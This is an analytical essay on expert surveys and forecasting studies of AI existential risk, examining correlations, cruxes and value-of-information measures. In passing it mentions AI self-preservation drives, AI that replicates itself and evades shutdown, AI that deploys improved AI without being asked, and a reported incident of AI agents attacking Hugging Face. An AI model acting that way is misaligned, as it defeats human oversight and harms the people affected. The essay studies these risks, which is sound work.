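In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about several of these questions, which makes it possible to see how their opinions go together. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent replied. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey.

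Participants rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short passage about AI, and rated the statements again. Field drew the statements from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, which is a higher standard than matching a professional. The table gives the share of participants who agreed with each statement before reading the passage, and each statement's correlation with the first.

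| Statement | Agree | Correlation with the first statement | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | – | Distance to AGI |
| Some AIs may be moral patients whose welfare matters | 57% | Minimal | None of the five uncertainties |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | −0.31 | Need for new methods |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 0.22 | Alignment difficulty |
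| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 0.33 | Alignment difficulty, indirectly |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 0.23 | Alignment difficulty |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | −0.29 | Alignment difficulty |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 0.30 | None of the five uncertainties |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | −0.24 | Alignment difficulty, indirectly |

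None of the survey's statements cover how fast compute or algorithms are improving, takeoff speed, or the number of leading labs. The survey can therefore test only one of the links discussed so far, the link between thinking AGI is close and thinking it will be hard to control. Respondents who think AGI is close expect it to be only slightly harder to control than other respondents do. The statement about AGI being close shares 5 percent of its variance with the one about turning AIs off and 8 percent with the one about self-preservation.

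Even this link is partly a matter of definition, because the first statement combines a date with an attitude. Two people who both expect AGI in 2060 could answer it differently if only one of them thinks 2060 is soon enough to worry about. The statements about overstated risks and about researchers' concern also measure how worried people are, so some of their correlation with the first statement comes from this shared content.

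### When people want AGI

Field also asked when developers should build AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. The paper calls these answers "timelines", but they are preferences rather than forecasts. The correlation between these preferences and responses to the first statement is only 0.09, which is not statistically significant. The preferences are related to views on control, however. Those who want AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who never want it rated it 1.8.

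Field lists a preference for shorter timelines among the features of the less worried group. Mistaking this preference for a forecast would reverse the finding, because it would imply that people who expect AGI soon are less worried. The first statement suggests instead that people who consider AGI distant are more likely to think the risks are overstated.

### Two clusters of statements

Field concluded that experts hold one of two worldviews. In the "controllable tool" view, AIs will have no goals of their own, people can turn them off, and the risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The evidence is a network diagram in which a line joins two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant.

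A correlation of 0.25 is a low threshold, since it means that two answers share about 6 percent of their variance. If both answers followed bell curves and each were split at its median, 58 percent of people would be in the same half on both, compared with 50 percent if the answers were unrelated.

The diagram also groups statements rather than people. Correlations of this size fit a single spectrum, with most experts near the middle, at least as well as they fit two separate camps. Many experts held views from both clusters. Since 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20 percent agreed with both. Showing that there are two camps would require evidence about individuals, such as overall scores that bunch at both ends of the scale.

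The individual correlations are imprecise too. Their p-values imply about 82 answers for each pair, not 111. At that sample size, the strongest correlation in the table, 0.33, has a 95 percent interval from 0.12 to 0.51. The nine statements and the question about preferred timing make 45 pairs, and if none were related, about one would pass the diagram's threshold by chance. Chance at that rate can't explain why the first statement correlates significantly with all seven of the statements that have figures in the table. But Field chose the statements in the diagram because they had the strongest correlations, so a repeat of the survey would probably find weaker ones.

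### How noisy answers hide a correlation

Other errors make the correlations too weak. Someone who hesitates between "agree" and "neutral" may choose differently on another day, and five options can't record small differences of opinion. The reliability of a question is the fraction of the variance in its answers that reflects lasting differences between people. If the errors in two questions are unrelated to each other and to people's real views,

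observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between two questions is 0.5 and each question has a reliability of 0.6. The measured correlation will then be 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.3, and the apparent shared variance will be 9 percent instead of 25 percent. Most of the correlations in the table are close to 0.3, so the true correlations could be moderately strong.

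Noise also inflates the effective number of dimensions. If we leave out the statement about moral patients and assume that every pair of the other eight is correlated about as strongly as the first statement is with the other seven, the earlier formula gives 5.2 effective dimensions out of eight. Correcting for a reliability of 0.6 lowers this to 3.2.

The 0.6 is illustrative because Field did not publish reliabilities. Comparing the first and second ratings of the 87 people who continued past the reading passage could provide a rough estimate, since the passages changed few opinions. The correction would be too large if the errors were correlated. For example, some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which makes positive correlations stronger and negative ones weaker. The table shows little sign of this, since its positive and negative correlations are about the same size on average.

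### One milestone, two dates

Differences in how people interpret a question can create far more noise than indecision does. The best-known example comes from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116.

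A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the second date should not be much later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of people can't explain the gap. The gap exceeded 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, put the date for occupations 122 years away.

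Nobody knows why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. People were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only when they were asked about tasks. Before answering about all occupations, they had to consider four specific jobs, including surgeon, and name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that people may think of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may estimate when employers will adopt AI instead of when it will be able to do the work. Wording also affected the forecasts for tasks. People who gave a year for each of several probabilities put the 50 percent point for all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away.

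A question's wording distorts correlations when people in the same survey interpret it differently, but not when it delays everyone's answer by the same amount. Suppose experts' real views on the wait for AGI typically differ from the average by a factor of two, but half of them answer as if the question were about tasks and half as if it were about occupations. Grace and colleagues reported waits of 24 years for tasks and 93 years for occupations. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in interpretation would then produce almost as much variance as the difference in opinion, and the reliability would be only 0.51. A true correlation of 0.5 with some perfectly measured belief would appear as 0.36.

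More recent surveys have used different definitions and asked different people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. That survey, from April and May 2026, counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A February survey of AI safety leaders got a median of 2033 for AI able to automate more than 90 percent of all jobs, including physical ones. These figures don't separate how much of the 17-year difference comes from the definitions and how much from who answered.

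### Forecast dates and risk estimates

The February survey also asked about risk, so it comes closer than Field's to measuring whether people with short timelines are more worried. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. The correlation between this estimate and the year by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving was −0.25, so people with earlier dates tended to give higher risks. With 59 answers, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

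Overlap by definition probably has little effect here, because even the latest of these AGI dates, 2045, leaves 55 years for a catastrophe before 2100. The choice of participants is a greater problem. Someone who expects AGI late may attend such a summit only if they consider it very dangerous, while someone who considers it less dangerous may attend only if they expect it soon. This selection would hide some of the negative correlation among experts in general.

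A similar pattern appears when two very different groups answer the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 forecasters, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines that could do every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the corresponding date was 2047, and 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance. The group with shorter timelines was more worried, but people who follow an AI forecasting newsletter differ from conference authors in many other ways.

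### A shared view of how AI works

These beliefs may go together because they follow from a general idea of what AI is. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software will expect it to have no drives and to stop when its user turns it off. They will also expect AGI to be distant if they think it requires more than ordinary software. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of speakers' arguments about AI risk, includes reasoning that the risk is less urgent if timelines are long. The study of sceptics and concerned forecasters discussed next also traced part of their disagreement to worldview.

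The correlations in Field's survey all have the signs that this explanation predicts. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also forecast faster gains on benchmarks. These beliefs don't have to go together, because a forecaster can expect rapid gains but consider benchmarks a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI gives trust in benchmarks as a measure of this progress as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who has short timelines, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

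Two of Field's results fit less well. The statement about moral patients is nearly unrelated to the others, although people who see AI as an agent might be expected to care more about its welfare. And the belief that AGI is distant correlates about as strongly with the belief that safety work wastes time (0.30) as with doubt about existing methods (0.31). No account of how AI works implies that safety research is a waste of time. A general attitude towards AI safety would explain the correlations about as well as a shared technical model.

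### Shared reading and social circles

People could acquire such an attitude from what they read and who they know. Field asked participants how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same things, including their own survival. Participants who knew more about these ideas were less likely to think that people can always turn AIs off (r = −0.30) or that the risks are overstated (r = −0.23). Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

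The inference is weak, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and because familiarity with the alignment problem itself correlated at only about 0.1 with the same beliefs. Field marks 11 of 15 such correlations as statistically significant, including some of about 0.1, but with 111 people only about six are large enough to be significant. Familiarity is also too weakly related to the beliefs to explain the clusters. If familiarity with instrumental convergence were the only link between the two beliefs just mentioned, they would correlate at 0.30 × 0.23, or about 0.07, well below the diagram's threshold. Noise in the familiarity ratings could hide a stronger relationship, but it would have to be much stronger to explain the clusters.

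Experiments give mixed results. Field's passages, which took less than five minutes to read, had no clear effect, but with four groups of about 22 people, only a large effect would have been detectable. An event at Harvard seems to have had a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate of existential risk among 89 attendees rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. There was no comparison group, so some of that rise could reflect what people thought the organisers wanted to hear.

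AI researchers don't seem to need to read about AI risk to be concerned about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome was 5 percent, the same as among all respondents. According to Grace and colleagues, those who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers, so reading may matter more for the most worried respondents than for the typical one.

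A shared background can link people's timelines to their risk estimates even if they have never met. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines that could do every task to arrive 11 years earlier than other respondents did, and AI Impacts found that they also gave higher median estimates of extinction risk. Differences in education or culture probably affect both answers.

Social circles are easier to see among the 59 safety leaders. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and had given them memos by the central figures behind those ideas. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Even if so, people who have attended the same events for years would already have heard the arguments.

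### Profession

Profession could also create clusters, and its effect is the easiest of the three to estimate. In Field's survey, the average rating for "AGI is too far away" was 1.9 among safety researchers, 2.9 in industry and 3.2 among academics. Removing the differences between these groups lowers the correlation with "risks are overstated" from 0.33 to about 0.25, and the correlation with "we can always turn AIs off" from 0.23 to about 0.14. These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded averages, but they suggest that profession accounts for about a quarter of the first correlation and two fifths of the second.

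Nearly all of that effect comes from a few safety researchers. The published percentages suggest that 86 people stated their profession, only eight of them safety researchers, and that group's averages are consistent with seven answers. Because most of the group came from one fellowship, the survey can't separate the effect of their work from that of their colleagues and shared reading. Some probably chose safety research because they were already worried.

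A shared view of AI is still the most plausible explanation for much of what profession doesn't explain, but Field's questions can't distinguish it from a general attitude to AI safety. A better survey would ask each expert when they expect AGI and how great they think the risk is, then how great it would be if AGI arrived ten years earlier. That would show whether experts think the timing affects the danger, or whether their answers on the two are linked only because of differences between experts.

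## The search for cruxes between sceptics and concerned forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked forecasters conditional questions of this kind in two studies. The first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast risks to humanity, debated them in teams and revised their forecasts. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts, about 30 of them on AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median chance given to AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts.

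In a survey after the tournament, respondents estimated how high the risk would be if AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Under this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The ratio between the groups therefore shrank only from about nine to six, while the gap widened from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. The ratio falls to three if respondents instead assume that world output grows by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. Only about 23 experts answered, so the difference between six and three may be noise, but the groups disagree under either assumption.

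### Eight weeks of argument

The second study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, looked for the source of the disagreement. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. It ran in April and May 2023, and *Risk Analysis* published it in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10 percent.

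The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse in population or output lasting at least a million years. They read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls every two weeks in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

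Neither group's median estimate moved far. The sceptics' went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the way governments and the public responded to AI that spring, not the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap, because each group could state the other's best arguments well. Small shifts are also common in this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars surveyed reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated.

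### How far one answer would move one person

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which resolve by the end of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that an event, C, would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe, U, if it did. Those two numbers and a participant's overall risk estimate determine the risk if C does not happen.

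Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 percent and finds a crux with a 20 percent chance of happening. The participant's estimate drops to 6.2 percent if it happens and rises to 29.7 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, these two estimates must average to the original 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

The value of information combines the size of each change with its probability:

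value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p))

D measures how far a new probability, q, is from the old one, p. With base-10 logarithms, the crux in the example has a value of 0.013. The best possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe was going to happen. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 25 percent chance, that question would have a value of 0.244, so the crux provides about 5 percent of the maximum. These numbers also imply a correlation of −0.22 between the event and the catastrophe within this person's forecast, or a shared variance of just under 5 percent.

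The most informative question provided 5.3 percent of the maximum possible information for the median concerned participant and 9.5 percent for the median sceptic. A question that moved a 1 percent estimate to either 3.4 or 0.4 percent would also provide 9.5 percent, but its shared variance would be only 1.4 percent. The measure uses logarithms to give more weight to proportional changes in small probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted this because they think a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 percent.

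The table shows some of the questions that were most informative for either group. Its value columns give the median share of the maximum value of information.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Value, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Value, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 2.43% | 3% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.00% |
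| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 0.00% | 20% | 0.45% |

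Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people whose reasoning it already trusts. After that, the most informative questions were about alignment for the concerned group, and about lethal technology and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour for the sceptics. The METR question was the only one from which both groups would learn much. The median member of each group would learn nothing from six questions, including whether the American economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year until 2030. With 11 people in each group, most of the ranking is noisy, although the first question in the table stayed near the top for the concerned group when Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants.

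### How far one answer would close a gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The value of discrimination measures the change in the gap between them:

value of discrimination = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C + P(not C) × disagreement if not C]

Disagreement here means how much each person's forecasting score would improve, on a logarithmic scale, if they adopted the other's estimate and the other were right. The two people usually give C different probabilities, so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds.

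The METR question was the best shared crux. The table shows how it would affect a typical pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues named Blake (the sceptic) and Yael (the concerned participant).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
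| Risk if METR does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is 22 percent. On the logarithmic scale, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35 percent, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to 1.2 percentage points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of 1.0 percentage points, or 4.6 percent.

If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried and the gap between them would widen. The gap is still expected to narrow, because the finding probably won't come and its absence would reassure Yael. If they had given the finding the same probability, the expected gap in percentage points would not change, because each person's average future estimate must equal their present one. A question can be expected to narrow a gap only if the two people disagree about how likely the event is. The 5 percent is therefore a rough measure of how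 much of their disagreement about catastrophe comes from their disagreement about this event.

Rosenberg and colleagues compared all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The METR question, which they asked in two versions, was the best shared crux for 49 pairs. Resolving other questions was likely to push people apart. For example, the question about alignment researchers changing their minds would widen a typical gap by about 10 percent. The researchers would probably stay worried, which would make the concerned participant more worried and leave the sceptic unmoved.

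### Similar odds on powerful AI, four centuries apart on its effects

The groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans cognitively in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked by what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

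If takeoff is measured from the first milestone to the second, this is mostly a disagreement about takeoff speed. Someone who held both of the sceptics' median views would expect takeoff to last at least 350 years, while someone who held the concerned group's would expect about two decades at most. The groups may also disagree about timelines, since two people who are 90 percent sure of powerful AI by 2100 could expect it in different years, such as 2035 and 2090.

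The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. A few important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, and AI might be slow to master physical work. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20 percent chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4 percent for the concerned group.

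Some of the 405-year gap may come from the wording of the question. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that served them well, or if people gradually became artificial beings. Participants who answered such questions differently could give very different dates even if they expected the same future.

Part of the disagreement about risk comes from the 2100 deadline. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The median probability of at least one of these outcomes was 40 percent in the concerned group and 30 percent among sceptics. The concerned group gave a 35 percent chance of such an outcome before 2100 and 1 percent after 2200, whereas the sceptics gave 7.6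 percent and 20 percent for the same periods. An estimate of risk by 2100, like the forecasts of an AI takeover by a given date, by definition includes a judgement about timing.

### One outlook or several disagreements?

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the two groups differ in ways that go beyond AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups thought a long chain of specific events was unlikely, but sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps makes either outcome look improbable, as it did in the ten-step forecast of transformative AGI.

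The median forecasts support the view that the two groups differ in general outlook. The concerned group gave the higher probability on 30 of the 37 questions and the sceptics on only four. The 30 include questions about a war between major powers, an enforced pause in AI research and an American law requiring tests before AI is deployed. The concerned group gave the law an 80 percent chance, and the sceptics gave it 10 percent. A readiness to expect big changes by 2030 could explain the pattern better than a gloomy view of AI, which can't account for it because some of these events would be reassuring. A more mundane explanation is that superforecasters have learned from experience that most dramatic events don't happen before the deadline.

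Doubts about AI progress do not explain the sceptics' position either. The sceptics gave higher odds than the concerned group to AI writing long programs without bugs and to AI solving new mathematical problems. For the mathematical problems, the sceptics' median was 20 percent and the concerned group's was 10 percent. Both figures look low now that AI has solved well-known open problems.

Other results point to several separate disagreements. Most of the written arguments about risk concerned how soon AI would be capable enough, whether it would have goals that led it to kill people, how hard it is to kill everyone, or how well society would respond. Some of these disagreements can be partly isolated. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median was 1 percent among sceptics and 32 percent among concerned forecasters. The concerned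 group's median was therefore 32 times the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times for existential catastrophe. Doubts about whether AI could kill the last survivors thus seem to explain a substantial part of the gap, though not most of it.

People in the same group also interpreted the same event differently. The one question that resolves later, in 2070, is whether world output will have grown by more than 15 percent in a year by then. Every concerned participant gave this a higher probability than every sceptic did, and the medians were 43 percent for the concerned group and 2 percent for the sceptics. Across all 22 people, the correlation between this probability and their estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 0.72. Yet only ten of them thought that such growth would mean a higher risk, while eight thought it would mean a lower risk and four thought it would make no difference.

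Two concerned participants would have changed their risk estimates in opposite directions. Vincent thought that AI able to transform the economy would have much in common with AI able to destroy the world, so growth would raise his estimate to 60 percent. Stella noted that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so growth would mean that people had learned to control very capable AI, and it would lower her estimate from 10 percent to 1 percent. As in the typing example, a strong correlation between people is weak evidence of the correlation within each person's forecast. The 0.72 is also partly a product of recruitment. The organisers chose two groups with very different risk estimates, so any question on which those groups differ will show a high correlation with risk.

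Four of the 2030 questions relate to quantities that forecasters use to predict transformative AI. The table gives each group's median chance of each event, and its median risk of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Bears on | Concerned: chance; risk if yes, if no | Sceptics: chance; risk if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | Compute scaling | 12%; 10%, 26% | 5%; 0.05%, 0.11% |
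| The compute needed for leading performance in a major field falls 100-fold in a month | Algorithmic progress | 15%; 32%, 23% | 2%; 0.30%, 0.10% |
| Without being asked, AI writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | Takeoff speed | 10%; 30%, 21% | 2%; 0.21%, 0.10% |
| Most experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Alignment difficulty | 5%; 2%, 24% | 5%; 0.10%, 0.10% |

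On the first three questions, the median risk in both groups is higher if AI progresses faster. On the fourth, both groups gave the same probability, but the answer would greatly change the concerned group's view of the risk and leave the sceptics' unchanged. A single scale from slow to fast progress could explain the first three results but not the fourth. That difference may only reflect the sceptics' distrust of the judges, since the concerned group would choose the panel that decided whether alignment had been solved.

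Most plausibly, a broad difference in outlook affects many answers, and several narrower disagreements add to it. The study can't show how much each contributes because it had only 22 participants, recruited from opposite ends of the range of opinion.

### What two cruxes are worth together

Counting the separate disagreements would require knowing how the cruxes correlate, which Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure. Participants estimated the risk given one event at a time, never given a combination. The organisers expected some correlation, because AI that METR considers dangerous is also more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI. But they write that "we do not know how correlated each question is", so they can't say how people would react in 2030 to several surprises at once.

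Suppose someone puts the risk at 25 percent and is watching for two warning signs, each with a 50 percent chance of appearing. Either sign by itself would raise the estimate to 35 percent if it appeared and lower it to 15 percent if it didn't. The table shows how informative the two signs would be together in three illustrative cases.

| How the signs are related | Risk if both appear | Risk if one appears | Risk if neither appears | Joint value, share of maximum | Added by the second sign |
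|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45% | 25% | 5% | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| Same result 80% of the time (r = 0.6) | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Always the same result | 35% | – | 15% | 4.8% | 0% |

Each sign alone has a value of 4.8 percent in all three cases. If the signs are independent, the second adds slightly more than the first. If they agree 80 percent of the time, the second adds about a quarter as much, because most of its information is already available from the first.

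The difference grows with the number of cruxes, following the same formula as the value of several correlated sources. If ten independent cruxes each account for 5 percent of the variance in the catastrophe, together they account for 50 percent. If every pair of cruxes correlates at 0.5, the ten together account for only 9 percent, and adding more such cruxes could not raise the total above 10 percent.

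The finding that no single question closes much of the gap could therefore have two very different explanations. The two groups may have many small, separate disagreements, in which case the events of the next few years could resolve a good part of the dispute by settling them one by one. Or they may have one deep disagreement to which every question is only weakly related, in which case answering all 37 might narrow the gap little more than answering the best one.

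Adding up the published values would almost certainly count some information twice, because most participants seem to have considered everything an event would reveal about the world, not just its direct effect. Someone judging the METR question would have allowed for the other abilities such an AI was likely to have, so the value of that question already includes part of the value of the question about AI that writes AI.

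### The replication data and Conditional Trees

The public data do not fill this gap. For each participant and question, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* lists the chance of the event, the overall risk and the risk if the event happens. Researchers can use these figures to check whether people who expect one event also expect another, but this between-forecaster correlation would be imprecise. In a group of 11, two unrelated sets of answers can easily show a correlation as high as 0.6 by chance.

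The data contain almost no information about whether a participant expects two events to occur together. If someone gives each of two events a 20 percent chance, the correlation between them could be anything from −0.25, if they never coincide, to 1, if they always do. Knowing how much each event would change that person's risk estimate usually narrows this range very little. To find the correlation, the organisers would have had to ask at least one more question per pair, such as how likely the second event is if the first happens. With 37 questions there are 666 pairs, so the organisers would have had to choose a few important ones.

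The conditional estimates are also unstable. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour, it was 17 percent, below their estimate if it didn't happen. After more thought, they treated the disasters as lowering the risk rather than raising it, perhaps because some expected early disasters to prompt a strong response. If participants are this unsure of the effect of one event, their estimates for combinations of events would probably be even less reliable.

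In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a method better suited to overlapping cruxes. They asked experts to produce "simplified Bayesian networks" of informative questions about AI risk. In a tree of conditional probabilities, each branch assumes particular answers to the questions above it, so experts choosing a second question have to consider how much it would add once they know the first answer. The last column of the table of warning signs shows this quantity. A question that repeats the one above it adds nothing to the tree, even if it would be informative by itself.

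The study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series on a public forecasting site, takes the study's four most informative indicators for the years before 2100 and pairs each with the question of whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. As in the 2023 study, these pairs measure how each indicator relates to the outcome, but not how the indicators relate to one another.

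Forecasters could also locate a disagreement by exchanging whole models. The post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking someone else's questions and the links between them, and filling in one's own probabilities. If a sceptic did this with a concerned forecaster's model and got a high risk, the two would differ mainly about which considerations matter and how they fit together. If the sceptic's estimate was still close to 0.1 percent, they would differ mainly about the probabilities.

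### Did short-run accuracy favour either side?

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also made near-term predictions, some of which can now be checked. The typical expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the typical superforecaster in 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to benchmark results that later occurred.

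The experts were more worried about extinction than the superforecasters and made more accurate forecasts about the Olympiad, but that accuracy is weak evidence for their view of the risk. Both groups were wrong in the same direction, and people who study AI could be better at predicting its test scores without being better at predicting what it will do to humanity. The tournament's organisers also noticed that the two groups often agreed about near-term developments while disagreeing about extinction, and where their near-term forecasts agree, the results can't show which group to trust.

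A different measure of skill favoured the sceptics. Since nobody can yet check forecasts for 2050 or 2100, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent for superforecasters and 0.24 percent for AI experts, compared with 0.38 and 3 percent in the full groups. But only five AI experts were in that top fifth, and superforecasters outscored experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another. Skill at predicting peers' views is also a doubtful sign of skill at forecasting AI, because those peers had badly underestimated AI progress.

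These results give no good reason to prefer either group's view of long-run risk. The 2023 questions should eventually provide a better test, because the two groups gave very different probabilities for many of them. One question is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power, for instance by hacking on its own initiative. The median sceptic gave this a 5 percent chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 30 percent. OpenAI's pause in training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 comes close to meeting the condition, but pausing a system is not the same as disabling it. Even if the answer were clearly yes, the groups would remain far apart, with median risk estimates of 0.2 percent for the sceptics and 30 percent for the concerned participants.

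## How much expert disagreement is about the pace of AI

The sceptics and concerned forecasters of 2023 gave similar odds that AI would outperform people this century, but disagreed about what would follow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that economists who disagree about future growth likewise disagree mostly about what AI would do to the economy, and hardly at all about how fast AI will improve. The arrival date of transformative AI depends on both. If the two are separate uncertainties, a forecaster who becomes sure that AI is improving quickly has resolved only one of them.

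### Forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who took an average of about eight hours. They estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do nearly all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and does years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

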